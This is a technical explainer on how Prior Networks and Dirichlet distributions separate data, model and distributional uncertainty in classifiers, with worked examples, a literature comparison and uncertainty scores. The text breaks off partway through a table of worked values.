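# Data uncertainty and distributional uncertainty in deep learning, and how a Dirichlet distribution should express each

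## What are data, model and distributional uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning assesses how far to rely on a model's individual predictions. For classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, researchers usually sort uncertainty by its source. The input may be ambiguous, there may be too little training data, or the input may be of a kind missing from the training data. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales (2018) called these data, model and distributional uncertainty, and represented each by a factor in a formula. They also proposed the Prior Network, a type of neural network whose output is meant to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

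Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. One photograph shows an animal so blurred that it could be any of the three. Another shows a tractor, and the training data contained no tractors. For both photographs, the classifier gives each class a probability of one third. This is correct for the blurred animal, because cats, dogs and foxes each make up about a third of the photographs that look like it, and more training photographs would not change that. For the tractor, the probabilities don't correspond to any real frequency. A user would want to take a sharper photograph in the first case and keep the classifier away from tractors in the second, but the output is the same in both.

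### What a classifier outputs

A neural network for classification computes one real number per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The result π is a categorical distribution, a list of K probabilities that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the simplex. With three classes, the simplex is a triangle. At each corner, one class has all the probability, and at the centre, each class has probability 1/3. For both photographs, π is at the centre.

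Entropy measures how evenly a categorical distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c \ln \pi_c$$

Entropy is zero at a corner of the simplex and largest at the centre, where it equals ln 3 (about 1.10) for three classes. The distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is close to a corner, has an entropy of about 0.11.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

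$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The KL divergence between distributions p and q is zero only when they are identical, and its value depends on their order. If p is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and q is uniform, KL(p‖q) is 0.99 and KL(q‖p) is 1.98.

KL divergence also explains how a classifier can learn to output probabilities of one third. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) shows that the average of this loss over many examples is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the true label frequencies to the network's output. So if smudges of a certain sort are labelled "cat" a third of the time, the loss is lowest when the network outputs one third for "cat" on them.

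That argument covers only inputs from the training distribution, which is the unknown joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. The training set is a finite sample from it. An input from elsewhere is out-of-distribution. The loss did not constrain the network on such inputs, so the network's output for the tractor is a by-product of fitting the animals.

### The three definitions

Malinin and Gales define the three kinds of uncertainty by their causes.

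- Data uncertainty arises from the natural complexity of the data, such as overlapping classes, wrong labels or noisy measurements. More training examples do not reduce it.
- Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the right values of the network's parameters, given the training set. It shrinks as the training set grows.
- Distributional uncertainty arises from a mismatch between the training distribution and the distribution of the inputs at test time, which is also called dataset shift.

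They call data uncertainty a "known-unknown" and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". The blurred animal is a known-unknown because the training set contained enough smudges to establish how often each label goes with them, so only the label of this particular smudge is uncertain. The tractor is an unknown-unknown because the label probabilities themselves are uncertain.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the same distinction with a weather example borrowed from earlier work. A forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can estimate it at 20% but have little confidence in that estimate because she lacks data. The first case is uncertainty about the rain, and the second is uncertainty about the probability of rain. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, identifies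 data uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the exact probability of each label for a given input.

Suppose a third photograph is a perfectly clear picture of a fox, but only five of the training photographs showed foxes. The picture comes from the training distribution, but five examples leave many different parameter settings about equally plausible, and some of those settings would label the picture "dog". This is model uncertainty, and a few hundred more photographs of foxes would resolve it. Model uncertainty has no sharp boundary with distributional uncertainty, because inputs that are extremely rare under the training distribution and inputs that lie outside it are both absent from the training set. That is partly why many researchers never distinguished the two.

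Data uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a fixed choice of what to measure. More photographs of the same quality do not make the smudge less ambiguous, but a better camera does. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second is added.

### A formula with two factors, and one with three

Before 2018 the usual way to write down the sources was Bayesian. Let θ stand for all the parameters of the network, 𝒟 for the training set and x* for a new input. Then the probability of class c is an average:

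$$P(y=c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int \underbrace{P(y=c \mid x^*, \theta)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\theta$$

The second factor, the posterior over the parameters, gives the plausibility of each parameter setting in the light of the training set. The first factor is the softmax output of the network with that setting. One takes the outputs of all possible networks and averages them, with more weight on the more plausible ones. Data uncertainty is in the first factor, because even a network with perfect parameters should output thirds for the smudge. Model uncertainty is in the second, which is wide when many settings fit the training data and narrows as data accumulate. (Malinin and Gales add in a footnote that it narrows to a family of equivalent settings, because different parameters can compute the same function.)

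For a deep network, neither this integral nor the posterior inside it can be computed exactly, so in practice one averages the outputs of M networks. Training the same architecture several times from different random starting points gives a deep ensemble. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) uses Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation. It switches off random units of a single network at prediction time, so each pass runs a slightly different network. With either method, each member gives one categorical distribution for x*, and the ensemble gives a cloud of points on the simplex.

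The tractor has no factor of its own in this formula. It can show up only through the second one, if the plausible parameter settings happen to give widely different outputs on tractors. Bayesian methods aim for just that: a tight cloud near the training data and a scattered one far away. Malinin and Gales objected that with tens of millions of parameters it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that guarantee this behaviour, and that running many networks is expensive. Their remedy was to insert a third factor:

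$$P(y=c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{P(y=c \mid \pi)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\pi \mid x^*, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\pi\, d\theta$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The training set makes some parameter settings plausible. A network with a given setting maps the input to a distribution over the simplex, whereas a softmax network would map it to a single point. Each point π of the simplex gives class c the probability π_c, so the leftmost factor is the c-th entry of π.

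The new middle factor is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over categorical distributions. The label probabilities for an input are well determined if this distribution is concentrated around one point of the triangle, whether a corner or the centre, and poorly determined if it is spread over the whole triangle. Malinin and Gales use a Dirichlet distribution, which should be sharp in a corner for a clear input, sharp in the centre for an ambiguous one and flat for an unfamiliar one.

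The factors depend on one another. When the parameters are uncertain, the middle factor varies across their plausible settings, and so do the estimates of the label probabilities. Bayesian statistics already used such hierarchies, mostly to make models more flexible. Malinin and Gales added the extra level so that the distribution over π could be examined before it is averaged out. Integrating over π first gives back the two-factor formula and loses the information about how sharp that distribution is. If θ is integrated out first, the result is a distribution over the simplex for this input, from which a Bayesian ensemble only draws samples.

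*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) sets out three levels of uncertainty, then drops model uncertainty. The integral over θ is still intractable, so the paper assumes that a single trained setting of the parameters will do, given enough training data and suitable regularisation. The posterior then collapses to a spike at that setting, leaving only p(π | x*, θ) with θ fixed. In the public NeurIPS reviews, the first referee called this step a surprise, said it did away with the whole hierarchy, and asked why the paper spent time on model uncertainty when it no longer contained any.

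The complaint is right about the method. A single Prior Network represents data uncertainty and distributional uncertainty, but leaves out model uncertainty, which comes from having too few foxes in the training data to fix the parameters. The formula still has some use because it shows where model uncertainty would go. An ensemble of Prior Networks would restore it, and Malinin and Gales list a measure for that case.

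### Why one output is not enough

The entropy of a softmax output depends only on π. Both photographs give π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so both have entropy 1.10, and they also match on the largest class probability and any other score computed from π. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so logits of (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) both produce thirds. The overall level of the logits could in principle distinguish a smudge well represented in the training data from a tractor, but softmax discards it, and cross-entropy training does not shape it because the loss depends only on the output.

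Malinin and Gales showed the problem with using entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs on artificial data with three classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in the plane. They trained a small Prior Network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, to output a sharp Dirichlet on these points and a flat one away from them, then measured the entropy of its average prediction. When the clouds were narrow and did not overlap, entropy was low where the data lay and high elsewhere. When they widened the clouds fourfold so that the classes overlapped, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from all the data, so it could no longer distinguish the two regions. Entropy can therefore be a decent detector of unfamiliar inputs when the classes are cleanly separated, but it breaks down when real ambiguity is common.

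An ordinary softmax network may not even assign a probability of one third to each class for the tractor, and could instead assign 0.98 to "fox". Some methods from before 2018 explicitly trained networks to give high-entropy outputs on unfamiliar inputs. This addresses the false confidence, but the network's output for the tractor is then indistinguishable from its output for the smudge.

Several networks together carry more information than one. Suppose that three networks all output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the blurred animal. For the tractor, the first outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the second (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and the third (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The average is one third each in both cases, with entropy 1.10. But the individual outputs have an entropy of 1.10 for the smudge and only 0.11 for the tractor. The difference between the entropy of the average and the average of the entropies is the mutual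 information between the label and the parameters:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{disagreement}} = \underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\!\left(\pi^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}}$$

The mutual information is 0 for the smudge and 0.99 for the tractor. It equals the average KL divergence from each member's output to the mean output, so it measures how spread out the outputs are.

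The networks differ on the tractor because training never constrained their predictions there. They started from different random parameters and reached different solutions, which all fit the animals but extend to tractors differently. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a paper on getting uncertainty out of a single network, demonstrates this with five softmax networks trained on one-dimensional inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a gap in the data between −2 and 2. Every network had high entropy at points where both labels occurred. Inside the gap, the networks' predictions differed, and a single network's entropy could be high, low or anywhere in between. Mutual information was high in the gap, while the entropy of the averaged prediction was high both in the gap and at the ambiguous points.

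The separation is much less clean on real images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy across ensemble members, and finds that mutual information differs little between them. Mutual information also varies far less than average entropy, so it contributes little to the total. Adding it to average entropy improved detection on one set of unfamiliar images, Textures, and worsened it on two others. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) still uses mutual information across five networks to decide which ultrasound images to hold back from automatic triage, but presents the score as a proxy that does not fully separate the kinds of uncertainty.

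### Where the names come from

Much of the literature calls data uncertainty aleatoric (to do with chance) and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic (to do with knowledge). The distinction is as old as probability theory, which the philosopher Ian Hacking dates to the decade around 1660 in *Duality* (2006), a chapter of his book *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975. Hacking called probability Janus-faced, after the Roman god with two faces, because the word can mean how often something happens or how strongly one has reason to believe it.

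Engineers who study the reliability of structures distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller's situation. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, make the same point with a die. Its roll is random to someone who measures nothing, but fully predictable to someone who could measure its starting position and every movement.

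Kendall and Gal did most to popularize the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep learning. They define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's parameters, "often referred to as *model uncertainty*". They also observe that one can identify examples from outside the training data by their epistemic uncertainty, but not by aleatoric uncertainty alone. On this account, uncertainty about the tractor is model uncertainty, which is how Bayesians have generally treated it.

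In 2018, Malinin and Gales separated distributional uncertainty from model uncertainty, which they also called "epistemic". Their 2019 paper uses the term "knowledge uncertainty" and gives both "epistemic" and "distributional" as synonyms for it. The change makes sense because they had already fixed the model's parameters to a single set. Total uncertainty then has only two parts, and all the other names apply to the part that isn't data uncertainty.

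| Source | Overlapping classes | Parameters not settled by the data | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | aleatoric | epistemic, or model | epistemic |
| Malinin and Gales, 2018 | data, or aleatoric | model, or epistemic | distributional |
| Malinin and Gales, 2019 | data | no separate term | knowledge, epistemic or distributional |

The phrase "model uncertainty" is also ambiguous, because it can be a verb with its object or the name of a kind of uncertainty. The third NeurIPS referee complained that the 2018 paper used it in both senses, even in the abstract, and suggested italics for the noun. The published abstract still uses both senses when it describes earlier methods that "attempt to model uncertainty due to distributional mismatch either implicitly through model uncertainty".

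Other researchers use different terminology. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the choice of model family, such as whether a linear model can fit at all. They call doubt about the parameters "approximation uncertainty", while Gruber and colleagues call it "estimation uncertainty". *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) counts unknown inputs among the causes of model uncertainty and treats distributional uncertainty as an optional extra that some methods represent explicitly.

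The clearest usage keeps the three terms from 2018 (data, model and distributional uncertainty) and reserves "epistemic" for the last two together. Researchers dispute whether these kinds can be separated. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the aleatoric/epistemic pair has too few terms for all the quantities people use it to describe. The first NeurIPS referee made a similar complaint in 2018, finding the pair not useful and the three terms much clearer and better defined. In the same report, the referee also objected to the missing parameter level.

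## What shape should the Dirichlet distribution take in each case?

The shape of a Dirichlet distribution depends on its K concentration parameters, α₁ to α_K, which are positive numbers. Its density at a categorical distribution π is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_K)}\; \pi_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots\pi_K^{\alpha_K-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \alpha_1+\cdots+\alpha_K$$

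The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole n. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one, so the product determines its shape. As π_c approaches zero, the density falls to zero if α_c is above 1 and grows without limit if α_c is below 1. If α_c is 1, the factor for class c equals 1 and doesn't affect the shape.

The mean and variance of each class probability are

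$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_c] = m_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\pi_c] = \frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{\alpha_0+1}$$

The means m₁ to m_K are the network's predicted class probabilities. Multiplying every α by ten leaves them unchanged, because the factor cancels, but makes the variance roughly ten times smaller when α₀ is large. This is why α₀ is called the precision.

### Counts of imagined observations

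The parameters are easier to interpret as counts. If we start from the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) and learn the labels of several photographs that look just like the one in question, each label "cat" has probability π_cat. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the density by π_cat, which raises the exponent of π_cat by one. After N_c labels of each class c, the result is a Dirichlet with parameters α_c + N_c. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of these methods, explains this update.

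Updating the flat Dirichlet with 99 "cat" labels gives (100, 1, 1), and updating it with 33 labels of each class gives (34, 34, 34). These observations are imaginary because a network outputs the parameters directly, without counting labels. But we can still interpret a precision of α₀ = 102 as the certainty about π that 99 relevant labels would provide.

### The three shapes

Malinin and Gales want a trained network to produce a Dirichlet distribution with a different shape in each of three situations. The classes in the table are cat, dog and fox, in that order.

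| Photograph | α | α₀ | Mean | Standard deviation of the cat probability | Shape on the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | sharp peak in the cat corner |
| The blurred animal | (34, 34, 34) | 102 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.046 | sharp peak in the centre |
| The tractor | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.236 | flat |

The density of (34, 34, 34) at the centre is about 42 times that of the flat Dirichlet, and the density of (100, 1, 1) in the cat corner is about 5,000 times that of the flat Dirichlet.

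The Dirichlets for the blurred animal and the tractor have the same mean and differ only in spread. *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Tsiligkaridis, 2019) uses the fact that each class probability on its own follows a Beta distribution, the two-class version of the Dirichlet, with parameters α_c and α₀ − α_c. It follows that the cat probability lies within 0.09 of one third about 95% of the time under (34, 34, 34), but only 24% of the time under (1, 1, 1). Draws from the first Dirichlet give every class a probability close to one third. Draws from the flat one might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and then (0.05, 0.6, 0.35), much like the outputs of an ensemble whose members disagree.

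### Cases in between

Many inputs fit none of the three descriptions exactly. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, but certainly doesn't show a fox. A suitable Dirichlet is (50, 50, 2), which has the same precision as (34, 34, 34) but peaks close to the midpoint of the edge between the cat and dog corners. This is still data uncertainty. The peak should sit at the label frequencies for the input, which are at the centre only when all the classes overlap equally.

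If the training set has only five foxes, adding their labels to the flat Dirichlet gives (1, 1, 6) for the clear picture of a fox. The mean for "fox" is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the density leans towards the fox corner but is spread out. Ulmer and colleagues use this shape for model uncertainty. A single Prior Network has no distribution over its parameters, so the spread of its Dirichlet has to represent both a shortage of training data and unfamiliarity. The difference between the two disappears as foxes become scarcer in the training set, since one fox gives (1, 1, 2) and none gives the flat (1, 1, 1).

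Ulmer and colleagues illustrate some of these shapes with measurements of the petals of three species of iris. They trained one Dirichlet network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a network with Monte Carlo dropout, and compared the outputs at three points. At a point where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network put all its density between those two species. The ensemble and dropout predictions mostly did the same, though some landed in the centre of the triangle. At a point far from all the flowers, the Dirichlet was almost flat, while the other two methods still favoured two of the species. This shows that a network can produce these shapes on two-dimensional data, but three chosen points don't show that it does so reliably. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that the shapes are idealised, and that nothing in the usual way of training neural networks encourages them.

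### Why softmax leaves the precision undetermined

A softmax classifier can double as a Dirichlet network. If one sets α_c = e^{z_c}, where z_c is the logit of class c, then the mean α_c/α₀ is exactly the softmax output. The only new quantity is α₀, and it has no influence on the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y:

$$-\ln \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} = -\ln \frac{s\,\alpha_y}{s\,\alpha_0} \quad \text{for any } s > 0$$

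For a photograph labelled "cat", the vectors (50, 0.5, 0.5), (100, 1, 1) and (1000, 10, 10) all have a loss of 0.02. The precision α₀ depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) have the same loss, but the first give a precision of 8 and the second a precision of 24,309. Malinin and Gales call the precision "degenerate" under this kind of training.

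Treating the output as a real distribution over π does not fix this. Tsiligkaridis averages the probability of the observed label over the whole Dirichlet and gets α_y/α₀ again. One label is a single draw, and the chance of a single draw depends only on the mean. With two independent labels for the same photograph, the precision would also matter, because the chance that both are "cat" is the squared mean plus the variance, which is 0.113 under (34, 34, 34) and 0.167 under (1, 1, 1). But most training sets have one label per image, so the developer has to shape the precision in some other way, such as with a loss that compares the output with a target Dirichlet.

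### Is flat the right picture of ignorance?

Malinin and Gales chose the flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs based on the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. Under this principle, all categorical distributions should be equally probable if there is no evidence for preferring one to another. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy also gives the flat Dirichlet.

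The usual objection is that a distribution can be flat on one scale and uneven on another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a cube whose side has an unknown length between 1 and 2 cm. If all lengths are equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the side is shorter than 1.5 cm. If all volumes between 1 and 8 cm³ are equally probable, the chance is 34%. Someone who knows nothing about the length knows nothing about the volume either, so it is hard to see why one answer should be better.

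Classifiers have the same problem with their list of classes. Under the flat Dirichlet over cats, dogs and foxes, there is a 25% chance that the probability of "cat" is above one half. If the developer merges dogs and foxes into a single class "not a cat", that chance becomes 50% under the flat Dirichlet over two classes, even though the tractor is equally unfamiliar in both cases. Interpreting (1, 1, 1) as "no observations" doesn't solve this, because it assumes that counting starts from (1, 1, 1), and statisticians also use other starting points, such as 1/2 for each class.

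The dependence on the number of classes becomes severe when there are many. With 1,000 classes, the flat Dirichlet has α₀ = 1,000. Each class probability has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the chance that any class has a probability above 2% is less than two in a million. So a distribution meant to express ignorance instead expresses near certainty that the input is highly ambiguous. For familiar inputs, the parameters of 1 on the incorrect classes also add up. A vector with 100 for the correct class and 1 for each of two other classes gives the correct class a mean probability of 0.98, but with 999 other classes the mean falls to 0.09. Reaching 0.98 would take a parameter of about 49,000 for the correct class.

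If α₀ stays small as the number of classes grows, the Dirichlet does not stay flat. With 1,000 classes and α₀ = 3, each α is 0.003, and almost all of the density is at the corners and edges of the simplex.

### Corners instead of a flat triangle

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argue for such corner-heavy Dirichlets on unfamiliar inputs, even when there are few classes. They worry that networks trained towards flat targets will confuse unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones.

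Even at the same precision, an ambiguous input has a more spread-out Dirichlet than a clear one. The vector (34, 34, 34) has a standard deviation of 0.046 per class, compared with 0.001 for the dominant class of (0.01, 0.01, 101.98). In practice the precision also falls for ambiguous inputs. The loss Malinin and Gales proposed in 2019 divides the target strength among the overlapping classes, and the networks Nandy and colleagues trained tended to output a lower precision for images they misclassified. So an ambiguous photograph might get (10, 10, 10) and an unfamiliar one (3, 3, 3). Both distributions peak in the middle of the triangle, with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.149 per class.

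If the network instead outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the unfamiliar photograph, the standard deviation is 0.413 and the shapes have little in common. There is about a 66% chance under this Dirichlet that one of the classes has a probability above 0.9, compared with 3% under the flat one.

A flat Dirichlet makes all label probabilities equally plausible, so the tractor photograph could show a clear cat or be too blurry to classify. A corner-heavy Dirichlet implies that the photograph almost certainly shows a clear example of one of the classes, and that only the class is unknown. Taken literally, both are wrong, since a tractor belongs to none of the classes. Nandy and colleagues defend the corner-heavy shape because it is easy to tell apart from the others, not because it describes the tractor accurately.

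Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a flat distribution describes ignorance better. With two classes, they compare a uniform distribution over the probability of a positive label with one that puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1. Someone with the second belief knows a good deal, namely that the outcome is not a matter of chance. Wimmer and colleagues therefore require a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the uniform distribution, and they criticise mutual information because it is highest for the second one.

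Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reject this way of arguing. They hold that measures of uncertainty don't need axioms, because they follow from the loss chosen to judge predictions. The logarithmic loss leads to mutual information, and the squared loss leads to the variance. Their derivation works for any strictly proper loss, meaning a loss whose average is lowest only for the true probabilities. Each resulting epistemic measure is the average of a convex function over the second-order distribution, minus the value of that function at the mean. For a given mean, this difference is largest when all the mass is in the corners, so a corner-heavy distribution has more epistemic uncertainty than a flat one with the same mean under any of these losses.

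I think the disagreement is mostly about what "uncertainty" should measure. If it measures how little someone knows about π, the flat Dirichlet is the natural extreme. If it measures how much learning π would help to predict the label, the extreme is a Dirichlet with its mass at the corners, where π completely determines the label.

Nandy and colleagues also tested the two shapes on images. They trained one set of networks to output flatter Dirichlets on unfamiliar images and another to output corner-heavy ones. They scored both by AUROC, the percentage of the time that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. With mutual information as the uncertainty score, the corner-heavy networks did better in all nine comparisons in the main results, by 0.1 to 3.5 points. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC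 against unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet was 92.2 for the flatter networks and 94.5 for the corner-heavy ones. The 2019 Prior Network scored 83.8, so most of the improvement over it in this case came from the new loss and not from the corners.

The corner-heavy shape is also hard to train for. When Nandy and colleagues kept the 2019 loss and only changed the target for unfamiliar images from 1 to 0.1 per class, the score fell from 83.8 to 80.4. With this target, the loss pushes the individual parameters down while pushing their sum up. The networks often ended up with some parameters above 1 and some below, which produced a single peak similar to the output for a familiar image. Tsiligkaridis rules out corner-heavy shapes by adding 1 to a non-negative output, which makes the flat Dirichlet the most uncertain one available.

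### Beyond the Dirichlet

A Dirichlet can't represent every state of knowledge. Because one number, α₀, controls the spread of all the classes, a Dirichlet can't express that "fox" has a probability of almost exactly 10% while the split between cat and dog is unknown. It also can't have two separate peaks inside the triangle. Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet because its formulas are easy to work with, but they mention two alternatives. A mixture of Dirichlets is a weighted sum of several Dirichlets and can have several peaks. A logistic-normal distribution draws the logits from a Gaussian and applies softmax, so class probabilities can rise and fall together, whereas in a Dirichlet any two of them are negatively correlated.

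A more radical alternative gives up probability at the second level. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, argue that a probability distribution has to divide a total mass of one among the options, which already takes more knowledge than an ignorant person has. They use possibility theory, which gives every π a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1, with the most plausible at exactly 1. The possibility of a set is the highest value within it, not a sum. Their version of the Dirichlet is

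$$\overline{\mathrm{Dir}}(\pi;\alpha) = \alpha_0^{\alpha_0}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\pi_c}{\alpha_c}\right)^{\alpha_c}$$

Here the parameters can be zero, and a factor with α_c = 0 equals 1. When they are all zero, the function is 1 everywhere, so no π can be ruled out.

On the triangle this looks the same as the flat Dirichlet. The match holds in general, so a possibility function with parameters (99, 0, 0) has the same contours as the ordinary Dirichlet (100, 1, 1). But the two support different conclusions. Under total ignorance, "the probability of cat is above one half" and "it is below one half" both have possibility 1, and this remains true with 1,000 classes or after merging dogs and foxes. The cube problem doesn't arise either, because a volume is as possible as the side length that produces it.

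In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on this basis did as well as or better than other single networks that output second-order distributions. However, their published training code adds 1 to every output, so α₀ is always above K and the trained network cannot represent the state of total ignorance that motivates the theory.

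## How is each kind of uncertainty read off a Dirichlet distribution?

A classifier that rejects uncertain inputs needs a score to compare with a threshold. Malinin and Gales list several scores, each with a closed formula in the Dirichlet's concentration parameters, so computing them takes one pass through the network and no sampling. The formulas here use natural logarithms. Some of the papers below use base 2, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

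### Total uncertainty and its two parts

The simplest scores depend only on the mean class probabilities, m_c = α_c/α₀. Maximum probability is the largest of them, and total uncertainty is their entropy:

$$P_{\max} = \max_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad H(m) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

Both describe how unsure the network is about the label, whatever the reason.

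Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of π under the Dirichlet. It estimates how unsure about the label someone would still be after learning π:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big(\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\Big)$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant, which cancels in the formula. For the flat Dirichlet over three classes, each bracket is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1, so the expected data uncertainty is 5/6, or about 0.833.

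Malinin and Gales derive the formula for expected entropy from the textbook result that the average of ln π_c under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀). Entropy involves the average of π_c ln π_c instead. Multiplying the density by π_c gives m_c times another Dirichlet density, with α_c raised by one, so the textbook result applies with α_c + 1 and α₀ + 1.

Mutual information is what remains of total uncertainty:

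$$\mathcal{I}(y,\pi) = H(m) - \mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big(\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big)$$

This is the same subtraction that measures disagreement in an ensemble, except that the average is over the whole Dirichlet. Ulmer and colleagues explain it as how much we would learn about π from one label. Suppose the tractor photograph is labeled "cat". The flat (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1), and the mean cat probability rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The same label turns (34, 34, 34) into (35, 34, 34), and the mean rises only to 0.34. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the Dirichlet after the label to the Dirichlet before it, averaged over the possible labels.

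Malinin and Gales propose measuring model uncertainty, which only an ensemble of Dirichlet networks can represent, by the mutual information between π and the parameters θ. This equals the differential entropy of the averaged density minus the average differential entropy of the members' densities. It has no closed-form expression because the averaged density is a mixture of Dirichlets.

### Differential entropy and vacuity

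Differential entropy applies the idea of entropy to the density on the simplex:

$$h(\alpha) = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_{c=1}^{K}(\alpha_c-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and has no lower limit. It is easier to read as a distance from the flat Dirichlet:

$$h(\alpha) = -\ln\big((K-1)!\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

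The flat Dirichlet has the highest differential entropy, which is −0.69 for three classes and −12.8 for ten, so a threshold chosen for one number of classes doesn't work for another. Differential entropy also depends on the coordinates. A density that is flat over probabilities is not flat over logits, so the cube problem applies here too.

Vacuity comes from the theory of evidence, which divides one unit of belief between the classes and "don't know". The evidence for class c is α_c − 1, the belief in it is (α_c − 1)/α₀, and vacuity is the rest:

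$$u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}$$

For the clear cat, with Dirichlet parameters (100, 1, 1), the belief in "cat" is 0.971 and the vacuity is 0.029. Vacuity depends only on the precision, not on where the Dirichlet peaks.

### Worked values for four shapes

The table adds a fourth vector, (0.22, 0.22, 0.22), to the three standard shapes. It represents the corner-heavy output that Nandy and colleagues train models to produce for unfamiliar images.

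| Photograph | α | Maximum probability | Total | Expected data | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | (100, 1, 1) | 0.980 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 | −7.25 | 0.029 |
| The blurred animal | (34, 34, 34) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 | −3.45 | 0.029 |
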